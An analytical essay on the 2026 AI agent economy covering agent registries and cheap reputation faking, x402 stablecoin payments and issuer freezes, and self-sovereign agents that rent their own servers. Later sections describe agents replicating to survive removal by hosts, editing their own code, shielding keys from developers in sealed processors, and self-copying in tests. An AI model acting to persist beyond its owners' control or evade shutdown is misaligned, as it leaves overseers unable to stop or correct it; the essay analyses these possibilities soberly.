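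Registrations have grown a lot since then. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 on 26 networks on 3 August. They counted fewer on Base and Ethereum than Xiong and colleagues had in May, so the two studies must count differently and don't give a reliable growth rate. By about 30 November, the commercial tracker ASPERN showed 2,358,039. It also probed 2,088 of the web hosts behind registered agents, and 613 responded in some way, while 279 responded normally. An earlier ASPERN snapshot, *independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, showed 941,317 registrations and 683 responding hosts. One host can serve many agents, but these figures don't show that the number of working agents grew along with the registry.

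The registry doesn't record which agents are self-hosted. Xiong and colleagues found that platforms had registered many agents in bulk. One platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses. Another registered agents running in the cloud, which a company could switch off, though it couldn't delete their entries.

### A good reputation for less than a cent

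A marketplace can require proof of purchase before it accepts a review, and it can close cheaters' accounts. ERC-8004 doesn't require proof. Its one firm rule is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate that agent, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet.

The registry's own summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average, which is easy to manipulate. Suppose an agent has four ratings averaging 60, and its owner wants an average of 90. A single new rating of 210 would be enough, and the registry would accept it because it doesn't limit scores to 100. If buyers' software ignored anything above 100, the owner would need twelve perfect ratings instead, which would cost about three cents at the typical fee on Base. Most real agents have so few ratings that they wouldn't need twelve. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one perfect rating would lift the median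 agent to 90, for 0.27 cents on Base or 5.5 cents on Ethereum. A rival could ruin a good average just as cheaply with one extreme rating.

Under the standard, buyers are meant to choose whose ratings to count rather than use the unfiltered average, so they need a way to recognise fake reviewers. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagged those that shared a source. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. Shared funding is only circumstantial evidence, since unrelated people may get their first money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores and labels, which looks automated. Removing the flagged ratings left 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base with none.

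At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a payment record nor a link to a task as evidence of a purchase. By late November, according to ASPERN, ten addresses had written 34 percent of all ratings, and 92 percent of rated agents had only one reviewer. A good record may also have been earned under a previous owner, because an agent's ratings go with its token when the token is sold.

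*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a defence that limits how much trust can pass from honest agents to a group of unknown ones, without needing to spot each fake. Creating more identities inside the group doesn't raise the limit. If honest agents were willing to risk $20 on the group in total, a thousand fakes would have to share that $20. The drawback is that an honest newcomer can't get any trust until someone vouches for them.

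### What strangers' agents can safely buy

If the stranger takes the two dollars and delivers nothing, the bookseller has little recourse. A blockchain payment is irreversible, and a lawsuit would require the stranger's name and cost far more than the translation. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that agents can't be shamed, imprisoned or meaningfully fined, so smart contracts must enforce their agreements. In Xu's example, the buyer's agent deposits the payment in a contract, the seller's agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract releases the money.

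A smart contract suits work that a program can check, such as a calculation. It can't easily check whether a catalogue reads well in Portuguese. The two agents could appoint a judge, but both would have to trust the judge.

The bookseller's agent can instead limit its risk to ten cents by sending ten entries at a time, paying ten cents per batch and checking each result before sending more. The stranger has a reason to deliver, because the next nineteen batches are worth more than the ten cents it could steal. This doesn't work for a large job that can't be split. If the bookseller had to pay $2,000 in advance, cheating would gain the stranger a thousand times as much as on the original job, but a new identity would cost no more. I therefore expect agents that deal with strangers to buy mostly small services whose quality they can check quickly.

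The sums Xiong and colleagues could trace are consistent with this. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents and the average was $16.74, counting only payments they could match to a single agent. But low demand could explain such small sums just as well as a lack of trust.

Agents whose owners already know each other can make larger deals, because the owners can exchange keys in person and settle disputes as they would in any other business. Trading tokens requires much less trust, because a smart contract can exchange one token for another in a single transaction that either completes for both sides or doesn't happen. An agent selling this way doesn't need to know who is buying, so the lack of trust that keeps a translation job small would do little to stop it from selling in a falling market.

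## Paying without an account

The bookseller can limit its risk by paying the stranger ten cents at a time, as long as each payment costs much less than ten cents to make. Cards are too expensive for this, with a minimum fee of about 30 cents according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts. They also require an account. x402, a protocol that the American crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets software pay very small sums from a crypto wallet. The payer needs no account or password, according to the documentation of Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company that supports the protocol. However, the seller usually needs an account, and several companies that handle the payment can refuse it.

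### One batch, from request to delivery

x402 builds payment into HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Visa recounts that the web's engineers set aside a reply code, 402 or "Payment Required", for this purpose in 1997, but card fees made small payments uneconomic.

Suppose the stranger's agent offers translations at a web address, and the bookseller's agent sends the first ten catalogue entries there. The stranger's server replies with the code 402 and its payment terms, which specify the blockchain, token, amount, address to pay and time limit. The stranger can refuse the sale at this point by not answering.

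If the terms are acceptable, the bookseller's agent signs an authorization. It states who pays whom, how much, and when it is valid, and it includes a number that prevents anyone from using it twice (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*). Amounts in USDC, the dollar stablecoin usually used, are written in millionths of a dollar, so ten cents appears as 100,000. The signature doesn't move any money yet. The agent attaches it to a second copy of its request.

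The stranger's server passes the authorization to a service called a facilitator, which checks that the signature is genuine, that the amount and address match the terms, and that the buyer has enough money. The facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. It can decline a payment, but it can't send the money to a different address, because changing the authorization would invalidate the signature. Coinbase runs the largest facilitator, which rejects payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. It also requires the seller's server to identify itself with a key from a Coinbase account, so Coinbase can cut off a seller as well as a buyer.

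If the check succeeds, the stranger's agent translates the ten entries. At the speed of Hegghammer's home machine, this would take about 40 seconds, within the 60-second limit in an example by Wang and colleagues. Translating the whole catalogue would need a longer limit, or the authorization would expire before the agent finished.

The server then asks the facilitator to settle the payment. To do this, the facilitator submits the authorization to the token's smart contract and waits for the blockchain to confirm the transfer. The contract rejects the transfer if the token's issuer has blocked either address. Whoever produces the blocks can also leave the transfer out. Most x402 money moves on Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. A single system run by Coinbase, rather than many validators, normally decides which transactions are included in Base's blocks. A user can bypass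 that system by submitting a transaction through Ethereum, but this may take hours.

Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, the server sends back the translation and a receipt. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that x402 cannot hold the money until the buyer receives the goods, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends a separate payment.

Sellers that deliver before settlement risk not being paid. A dishonest buyer can attach the same authorization to many requests at once, and all of the requests may pass the first check although only one can settle. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, using their own servers as the sellers. Two of the facilitators let them get goods without paying, and they rated ten others as high risk.

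Paying for all two hundred entries this way would take twenty transactions. With a newer option called batch settlement, the buyer deposits two dollars in a smart contract and signs a voucher for each batch, and the seller redeems all the vouchers in one transaction.

### Few facilitators and few spares

Anyone can run a facilitator, but a handful process nearly all payments. Wang and colleagues found that 15 facilitators handled 99 percent of the transactions they observed. Among those 15, Coinbase had about 49 percent of the transactions and 65 percent of the money. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, which covers payments up to 23 June 2026, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Coinbase had 64 percent of the settlements on Base, while a facilitator called Dexter had 68 percent on Solana, another blockchain. Across both networks, Coinbase, Dexter and a third facilitator, PayAI,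 handled about 86 percent of settlements. Many of these settlements were operators paying themselves, so the shares among genuine customers could be quite different.

Few sellers have a second facilitator ready. Wang and colleagues observed 53,576 servers, and only 3,629 (6.77 percent) used more than one. The second version of x402 made facilitators interchangeable, so a seller could switch by changing its server's settings and isn't necessarily locked in, as Wang and colleagues suggest. The greater danger is a sudden refusal or fault, since customers couldn't pay until somebody noticed and changed the settings.

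Coinbase also runs the Bazaar, a catalogue where agents look for paid services. Coinbase adds a service after its own facilitator has settled a payment for it. A seller that never uses that facilitator therefore has to find customers in other ways, such as those in the previous section.

Sellers can also do without an outside facilitator. The official x402 documentation page, *Facilitator*, calls the service optional but recommended. Sellers can check the signature and submit the authorization to the blockchain themselves, and Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator overview* describes an open-source program for this. Sellers who do this need their own connection to the blockchain and some of the network's native coin to pay fees.

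Ling and colleagues put the cost of settling all 136.7 million payments they counted on Base at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Coinbase charges only a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first thousand each month, so most sellers wouldn't save money by leaving Coinbase.

The buyer can submit the payment too. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) explains that x402's standard payment method uses a type of authorization that anyone may send to the blockchain. The bookseller's agent could therefore pay the network fee and submit its own payment. This only helps if the stranger's server accepts the transfer on the blockchain as proof of payment, rather than waiting for a facilitator to confirm it.

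Direct settlement appears to be rare. Xiong and colleagues note that an x402 payment looks like any other authorized USDC transfer on the blockchain, so nobody can count direct payments exactly. But Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million authorized transfers on Base in 280 days, and known facilitators submitted all but 3.6 million of them. Direct x402 payments therefore made up at most 2.5 percent of the total. The true share is probably much lower, because those 3.6 million transfers averaged about $200 each, far more than an agent would normally pay for a web request. The count leaves out payments to sellers that accept ordinary transfers without a signed authorization.

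### A dollar that its issuer can freeze

An agent that avoids every facilitator still depends on the company that issues the token. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the crypto-tracing company TRM Labs, found that USDC made up 99.6 percent of the $52.68 million that known x402 facilitators had settled since May 2025. The American company Circle issues USDC. x402 doesn't require USDC, and Coinbase's facilitator accepts many other tokens, but nearly every merchant in the catalogue that Hodge examined asks for USDC.

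The USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and checks it before each transfer, so a blocked address can neither send nor receive USDC. Circle says in its policy that it can block an address on every blockchain where it issues the token. It can't block individual tokens, so if the stranger's wallet held $2 of stolen money and $200 of honest earnings, a block would freeze both.

The policy allows Circle to block an address if USDC itself is under threat or if the law requires it. Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) says the company freezes money only when an authority legally compels it. A freeze can still affect businesses that nobody has accused of a crime. On 23 March 2026, Circle blocked 16 wallets at once under a sealed order from a US civil court. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) says the wallets belonged to working businesses, including casinos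 and payment processors, and that the businesses received no warning. Circle soon unblocked at least one of the wallets, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*.

One of the 16 addresses was a smart contract that connected two blockchains. Circle could presumably block a contract used for batch settlement in the same way. If it did, every buyer with deposits in that contract would lose access to them.

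Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens within an hour of a theft. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.4 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million of its own three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Issuers also froze some wallets that day that did not belong to hackers, according to Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026).

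American law is also making the ability to freeze compulsory. In April the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described a proposed rule that would require licensed issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject transfers, including those between other people's wallets. This becomes a condition of a US licence on 18 January 2027, according to *The off switch* (crypto research regulation lab newsletter, 2026).

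The issuer can freeze only addresses it has identified. The bookseller's agent can create a new address for free, and a ten-cent payment settles long before anyone could react. Freezing is therefore a greater threat to the money an agent keeps in its wallet than to its next small purchase.

### Money without an issuer

An agent can avoid Circle by using money that no company issues. The table compares four such options with USDC. The fees for bitcoin, ether and LUSD are calculated from the rates and prices that Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) displayed on 5 November. The other entries are typical values.

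| Way to pay | Who can block a payment | Value in dollars | Network fee | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC through x402 on Base | The facilitator, Circle or Coinbase's block-producing system | Close to $1 | About a quarter of a cent, usually paid by the facilitator | Seconds |
| Bitcoin or ether on its main network | No single company | Changes constantly | About 56 cents for bitcoin, 27 cents for ether | About 10 minutes for a bitcoin block; 12 seconds for an Ethereum block, but about 15 minutes until it is final |
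| Lightning with L402 | Nodes along the route, but the payer can try another route | Follows bitcoin | Usually under a cent, plus the cost of opening a channel | Seconds |
| LUSD, a stablecoin run by a smart contract | No single company | Usually near $1 | About 65 cents on Ethereum | Same as ether |
| Monero, a privacy coin | Nobody can block a chosen address, but exchanges can refuse the coin | Changes constantly | A few cents or less | About 2 minutes for a block |

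**Native coins.** Bitcoin and ether are their blockchains' own currencies, so they have no issuer that could freeze them. After the first freezes, the Binance thieves still held about $2.4 billion in the two coins. But this protection depends on the network. Basis Desk reports that a council with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, moved some of the stolen assets without the thieves' private key.

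Price changes are a problem for sellers with small margins. Ether was down 7.8 percent on the day of that report, so a seller who had accepted two dollars' worth before the fall would have had $1.84 left. The fee is also an obstacle, since sending ten cents of ether would cost 27 cents.

**Lightning.** The Lightning network makes small bitcoin payments cheap by keeping most of them off the blockchain. Two users open a channel by locking bitcoin in a shared address. They can then pay each other by signing new agreements on how to divide the money, and they use the blockchain again only to close the channel. An agent can also pay a stranger through a chain of other people's channels. The stranger's invoice contains the hash of a secret number, and each participant along the route gets paid only by passing the secret back towards the buyer, which prevents intermediaries from keeping the payment.

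L402 uses this for web purchases. The seller's 402 reply contains a Lightning invoice and an access token. Paying the invoice reveals the secret to the buyer's agent, which sends it back with the token. The seller can check the secret against the hash without asking a facilitator. But a seller can receive only as much as someone else has locked on the other side of its channels. A new seller may have to buy this capacity from a large Lightning company, which could refuse.

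LUSD is a stablecoin issued by a smart contract instead of a company. The contract creates LUSD when a borrower deposits ether worth at least 110 percent of the loan. Anyone can exchange one LUSD for about a dollar's worth of ether, so traders tend to buy it when it trades for less. Nobody can change the contract or block an address. If ether falls, the contract seizes any deposit worth less than 110 percent of its loan, which may add to the ether for sale as the price drops.

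Some stablecoins of this kind still depend on a company. DAI, which is older and larger than LUSD, held much of its backing in Circle's USDC. In March 2023 Circle revealed that part of its reserves was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents and DAI fell with it, so stablecoins issued by companies can lose their peg too.

**Privacy coins.** Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount of each payment. Outsiders can't tell which coins to refuse, so many exchanges refuse all of them. Binance stopped trading Monero in 2024, and a European Union law will bar crypto companies from handling such coins starting in July 2027. Monero is also awkward for an agent that makes frequent payments, because the change from each payment can't be spent for about 20 minutes. The agent would have to divide its money into many small amounts beforehand.

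### Why sellers ask for company dollars

The stranger has to pay for electricity in ordinary money. Large exchanges trade USDC for dollars at close to one for one, and Circle redeems it for its business customers. A seller paid in ether risks a fall in its price before converting it, and one paid in Monero first has to find an exchange that accepts it. USDC is also easier for buyers, because with x402 they don't need a second coin to pay the network fee. Each seller that asks for USDC gives buyers another reason to hold it, which encourages other sellers to ask for it.

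Sellers can also use newer payment standards designed for agents, but these generally keep a company in the path:

- AP2, which Google created, lets a merchant check that a user authorized an agent's purchase, and builds on the existing card networks.
- ACP, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets people buy from a merchant while talking to an AI assistant, so the assistant's provider and the payment processor can both refuse.
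- MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, accepts stablecoins or ordinary money for payments between machines, and both normally leave a company able to refuse, although *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that sellers can also settle payments themselves.

A buyer can reduce its exposure to freezes and still buy from sellers that want USDC. Suppose the bookseller's agent keeps $200 in ether and converts two dollars to USDC just before each purchase. A freeze would catch very little of its money, but a 7.8 percent fall in ether would cost it about $15, more than the price of seven catalogue translations.

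Keeping the $200 in LUSD would avoid most of that risk, but converting LUSD on Ethereum takes about seven times as much computing as sending ether. On 5 November, a conversion would have cost nearly two dollars, as much as the translation itself. The agent could spread that cost by converting $50 at a time, but a freeze could then block up to $50.

The stranger's agent faces a similar choice when it sells. It can refuse USDC and accept only Lightning or Monero, but few of the buyers who now use x402 could pay it. An agent that avoids every company able to freeze its money must therefore accept an unstable price, higher costs or fewer trading partners.

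Agents that trade tokens give up much less. Many already hold ether and are exposed to its price, and a two-dollar fee hardly matters on a $10,000 trade. They can also swap tokens without using USDC, so the companies that could stop a catalogue translation have less control over the kind of trading most likely to spread a cascade.

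## Agents that pay for their own computing

The stranger can stop the translating agent at any time by switching off the computer it runs on. But if the agent rented a server with its own earnings and nobody else held the key to its wallet, it could keep running for as long as it paid the rent, even if the stranger lost interest or wanted it to stop. It would no longer be self-hosted, though, and the company renting out the server could refuse to serve it.

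### Four levels of independence

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, the computer scientists Wenjie Qu, Xuandong Zhao, Jiaheng Zhang and Dawn Song describe four levels of independence from an owner. At level 1, an agent can carry out long tasks, but a person provides its accounts, computing and money and can stop it by closing the program.

At level 2, the agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. This is the break-even condition:

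expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Both sides cover the same period, such as a month. Inference is the cost of running the model, cloud is the cost of servers and storage, and retries are the cost of repeating failed work. A level 2 agent still runs in one place, so its host can stop it no matter how much money it has.

At level 3, the agent rents more servers and starts copies of itself on them. Its line can then survive the loss of any single copy, provided it meets the persistence condition:

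rate at which new copies start > rate at which others remove old ones

A level 4 agent can also change its own methods and code, for example when a website bans it or it loses a source of income. It tests each change and reverses any that make things worse.

The persistence condition depends on the break-even condition because new copies cost money, so an agent that only breaks even can't replace the copies it loses. If, for example, it costs $100 to start a copy and hosts remove one copy in five each month, each copy has to earn $20 a month above its running costs to keep the number of copies steady.

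Even a line that meets the condition can die out through bad luck. Suppose each copy starts an average of 0.3 new ones a month, and hosts remove an average of 0.2 per copy a month. If these events are independent, a line starting with one copy has a two-thirds chance (0.2 ÷ 0.3) of eventually dying out. For a line starting with ten copies, the chance is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 percent. But removals may not be independent. If all ten copies rented the same model from the same company, a withdrawal like Anthropic's in June would stop them all on the same evening.

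A developer may not want to give up all control of the copies. Qu and colleagues compare three ways of handling the copies' money. Each copy could keep everything it earns, all copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each copy could keep what it needs and pay the developer a share of the surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could also withdraw the money the copies need to pay for computing.

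### A monthly budget

Suppose the stranger's agent moves to a rented server and supports itself by selling two-dollar catalogue translations. It rents Kimi K3 at Moonshot's listed prices, so each catalogue costs 72 cents to translate. To find customers, it reads a million tokens of job requests and messages and writes 50,000 tokens, which costs another $3.75 a day. It pays $20 a month for a small server and $10 for tools such as web search, and it redoes one job in ten. Each job involves twenty payments at a quarter of a cent each. The model and payment prices are real, and the other figures are assumptions.

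| Item | Per month, with 124 jobs |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $248.00 |
| Inference for translations | $89.28 |
| Inference for finding work | $112.50 |
| Tools | $10.00 |
| Cloud server | $20.00 |
| Transactions | $6.20 |
| Retries | $8.93 |
| Surplus | $1.09 |

The agent needs 124 jobs a month to break even, or about four a day. That is a lot for an agent in the ERC-8004 registry, where the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in total. The budget is also fairly lean. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, an open model, or about $720 for a month of continuous work.

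Competition could make it much harder for the agent to support itself. At two dollars a job, it has $1.16 left after the costs of the job itself. If rivals pushed the price down to one dollar, it would have 16 cents left and would need about 900 jobs a month. Dean Ball suggests in Hyperdimensional that agents on freelance platforms will bid down the price of such work until it pays only for their subsistence.

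SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 human freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 percent less predictive of who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, while hourly rates became more predictive. If buyers choose among agents in the same way, an agent will find it hard to charge more than its rivals.

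For the same reason, cheaper computing may not make agents more profitable. It would lower every competitor's costs as well as the stranger's.

### Larger jobs

An agent might do better with larger jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. According to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, the median project was worth $200 and took a professional about 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

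Qu and colleagues cited the index as evidence that agents still struggled to earn money, because the best one had succeeded on only 2.5 percent of projects. That figure is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Those results date from the summer of 2026, and newer models may do better.

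All three models are closed, so their companies can withdraw them. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects.

It is unclear whether these success rates would cover an agent's costs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, or roughly $600 each on average. If an agent were equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, Fable 5 would earn about $95 per attempt and Opus 4.8 about $50. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and the other two models up to $50. Opus 4.8 would therefore roughly cover its model costs even if it always spent the maximum, while Fable 5 would have to spend well below its limit. Both would earn much less if they succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. On a $200 project, Fable 5's expected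 revenue is $32.

The index also gives agents their projects, whereas an independent agent would have to persuade clients to hire it. An agent that failed on five projects out of six would soon struggle to find clients. It could protect its reputation by submitting only its good work, but it would have to be able to tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and found that it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did.

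### What happened when people tried it

In February 2026, the programmer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source program that gives an AI model a crypto wallet and lets it rent servers, buy access to models, edit its own code and make copies of itself. Wen writes that if the agent cannot pay, "it stops existing."

In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed that thousands of automatons were already running. But he was paying at least some of their bills. He loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked, explaining that successful agents would keep their methods secret, as human traders do. He also expected most automatons to fail. There is no published figure for their combined earnings.

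Automaton also depended on several companies. Wen bought the machines for Conway Cloud, the service that rents servers to the agents, and could therefore turn them off. According to CryptoRank, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that the agents weren't self-sovereign because they ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. ForkLog also quotes him as saying that agents working so far from human feedback produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems. If he is right, that would also help explain why the agents have trouble finding customers.

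Two blogs written in the voice of agents give a sense of the finances, although nobody has audited their figures. Fortune Cat's *Surviving as an AI Agent* describes an agent on Conway Cloud that had $7.61 in credits left after more than 230 hours. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, describes an agent with a budget of $30 a day. It earned the $50 from a single client in the second week, so somebody else must have covered almost all its costs.

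Another experiment used OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. Alby (2026), a company that makes Lightning wallets, announced that an OpenClaw agent had created a "child" bot and paid for its infrastructure in bitcoin over the Lightning network. The agent rented a server from LNVPS and bought access to AI models from PayPerQ. Alby called this the first autonomous AI purchase on record, but did not report that the agent had earned any money. The experiment showed that software can buy what a new copy needs without a bank account, though LNVPS could still delete the server and PayPerQ could still refuse requests.

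The agents on Spore.fun came closest to paying for their own computing. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which sells computing for cryptocurrency, launched Spore.fun in December 2024. Each agent created its own crypto token on a website called Pump.fun, promoted it on X, and used money from the token to rent computing from Phala. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value in time, the agent had to shut itself down.

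*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the project for four months and included interviews with two of its developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all the descendants were gone, but the original still had $114,072 in its wallet. That is far more than the other experiments are known to have earned. But the money came from speculators, during the same boom that enriched other agents with tokens, so it doesn't show that an agent can earn a steady income from useful work.

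Spore.fun's agents also failed the persistence condition, although no authority tried to remove them. Trading bots called snipers bought up the first supply of each new token as soon as it appeared, which drove away other buyers and wiped out a generation of agents. The developers had to write new launch procedures to protect later generations. The agents therefore depended on human programmers as well as on Phala, Pump.fun and X, which could suspend their accounts.

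### What a sealed processor adds

Whoever controls a rented server can normally read the agent's memory and copy the key to its wallet. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that should prevent this. The processor encrypts the agent's memory, so the server's owner can't read it or change the program without detection. The agent can create its key inside the TEE and sign payments there without revealing the key.

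Outsiders can check what is running inside through remote attestation. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer can then hash the published code and compare the two hashes. If they match, the customer knows which program is running, although it may still have faults.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he that created the credentials for its X account and Ethereum wallet inside an Intel TEE, which kept its developers from using them until a timed release. If the stranger changed their mind, a TEE could similarly stop them from emptying the translating agent's wallet.

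But a TEE can't keep the agent running, because the server's owner can cut the power even without knowing what is inside. If the only copy of the key was in that TEE, the agent's money may be lost for good. The agent could share the key with TEEs on other machines, but it would need a safe way to decide which machines to trust. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from TEEs, especially when they have physical access to the machine.

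A TEE also does not protect an agent from what it reads. One Spore.fun agent's TEE kept its memory private, but that memory stored whatever strangers sent, and people on X found that they could repeat an insult to the agent until it began using the insult itself.

### Whether anyone could stop them

Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that agents of this kind leave nobody accountable for the harm they do. A cable company isn't responsible for what its customers send, and blockchain operators process payments without judging their purpose. The owner of a server can't see inside a TEE, and the manufacturer can't open it remotely. At each layer, somebody can reasonably say that someone else is responsible, and a victim can't sue the agent because it isn't a legal person.

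Compensation is hard to get when there is no one to blame for what an agent did, but a court can still stop the agent by ordering a hosting company to disconnect its server, even if the company did nothing wrong. The harder problem is finding the right server when its owner can't see what it is running. The search would be much slower if the agent had copies on many servers in different countries.

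Spore.fun is also a weak example of an agent that nobody can stop. Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* that even its developers could not terminate an agent after launching it, but their earlier case study describes a kill switch that let the developers terminate any agent at will. The case study is better evidence on this point because it drew on interviews with those developers.

Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could treat an agent as a limited kind of legal person. The agent would have to carry insurance, and a court could seize its money. People who launched it or profited from it would remain liable too. The scheme could work while the agent holds money that an issuer can freeze, but it would be harder to enforce against an agent that holds only ether.

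### How many there could be

Dean Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable. Useful agents already need many of the same abilities, such as working for long periods and making purchases. An agent with a long-term goal may also try to keep its money and computing because it can't reach the goal without them. Ball adds that people with considerable resources have told him they intend to release such agents. In controlled tests, some AI agents have copied themselves to other machines.

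These are good reasons to expect that some will exist, since one determined person could launch one, but we can't infer from them how many there will be, which Ball himself calls deeply unclear. He calls the cost of computing the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. The experiments suggest that demand limits them at least as much. An agent with customers could afford more computing, but Automaton's agents used up their credits without any published profit, and samiopenlife's agent found one client in 79 days.

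Qu and colleagues reply that an agent need only be profitable at a narrow task, or for part of the time. That is a fair point, and the rise in the Remote Labor Index makes it more plausible than it was a year ago. They also argue that even a few such agents could matter, and compare them to botnets, networks of hijacked computers. But botnets steal their computing, so their success doesn't show that software can earn enough to pay for its own.

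Agents might also earn more from crime than from translation, but crime would give hosts and the police more reason to look for them. Ball guesses that many self-sovereign agents will turn to crime, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue could drift into illegal work that its developer never intended.

An agent might not need to earn anything if it started with enough money. At a dollar an hour, the $114,072 in the Spore.fun wallet would pay for about 13 years of computing if it kept its value. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes hypothetical agents that carry out a dead person's wishes and spend only the returns on an endowment. At the same hourly cost and a 4 percent return, the endowment would have to be about $219,000. Cheaper computing would clearly help such an agent, because it has no competitors to push down its income.

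*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, another work of speculative design, argues that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but not die, since anyone can revive it by adding money to its wallet. This is true of a smart contract, which stays on the blockchain. An AI agent also needs its model and its memory, and a hosting company may delete both if the rent goes unpaid. The agent could then be revived only if someone had kept copies elsewhere.

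Long-term profit matters much less during a cascade. An agent that costs a dollar an hour to run needs only $24 to keep trading for a day, even if it would go bankrupt within a month. The need to break even therefore affects how many ownerless agents exist when a crisis begins, but would do little to stop them before it ends.

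## The infrastructure that self-hosted agents still depend on

An agent with enough money to last through a crisis may still lose its connection to the market. The stranger's translating agent runs its own model on its own graphics cards, but other people control its route to the blockchain, its internet connection and its power supply. The table lists these layers from the top down, with rough estimates of speed counted from the moment someone decides to act.

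| Layer | Who can cut it | How fast | Smallest unit they can cut | What the agent can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain access | The access company | Seconds | One account | Another company, or its own node |
| Rollup sequencer | The rollup's operator | Seconds | One address | A slow route through Ethereum, or another blockchain |
| Validators' servers | Hosting companies | Minutes | One validator's server | Validators elsewhere |
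| Domain name | The company that registers it | Minutes to days | One name | Another name, or a numeric address |
| Internet connection | The internet provider | Minutes | One household | A mobile or satellite link |
| Chips | A licence issuer, if chips needed licences | When the licence expires | One chip | Older chips |
| Electricity | The power company | Minutes | One building | A battery or generator |

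An agent can replace the services at the top fairly easily but would have a harder time replacing those at the bottom. Many people unconnected to the agent also rely on those bottom services.

### Reaching the blockchain

The computers that keep copies of a blockchain and pass on new transactions are called nodes. An agent has to ask a node how much money it has, and it has to hand each signed payment to a node. Many developers rent this access from an RPC provider, a company that answers such requests over the internet. (RPC stands for remote procedure call.)

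A fault at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 showed what happens when this access fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it began at 06:48 UTC on 20 October and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other and left a blank entry for DynamoDB, a widely used database. Other software could no longer find the database, and the disruption spread to services that relied on it.

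Infura, a large RPC provider, began investigating failures at 07:16. Its incident log covers seven networks, including Ethereum and Base (Infura, 2025). Infura applied a fix at 10:22, but the fault had returned by 15:40, and the second fix came at 22:26. An agent that relied only on Infura could therefore have been unable for hours to make payments, even if the blockchain was working normally.

Infura redirected some customers to partner companies, but only those on certain plans who had switched on a backup option. An agent can arrange its own backup by opening accounts with several providers, though this helps less if those providers all rent servers from the same cloud company.

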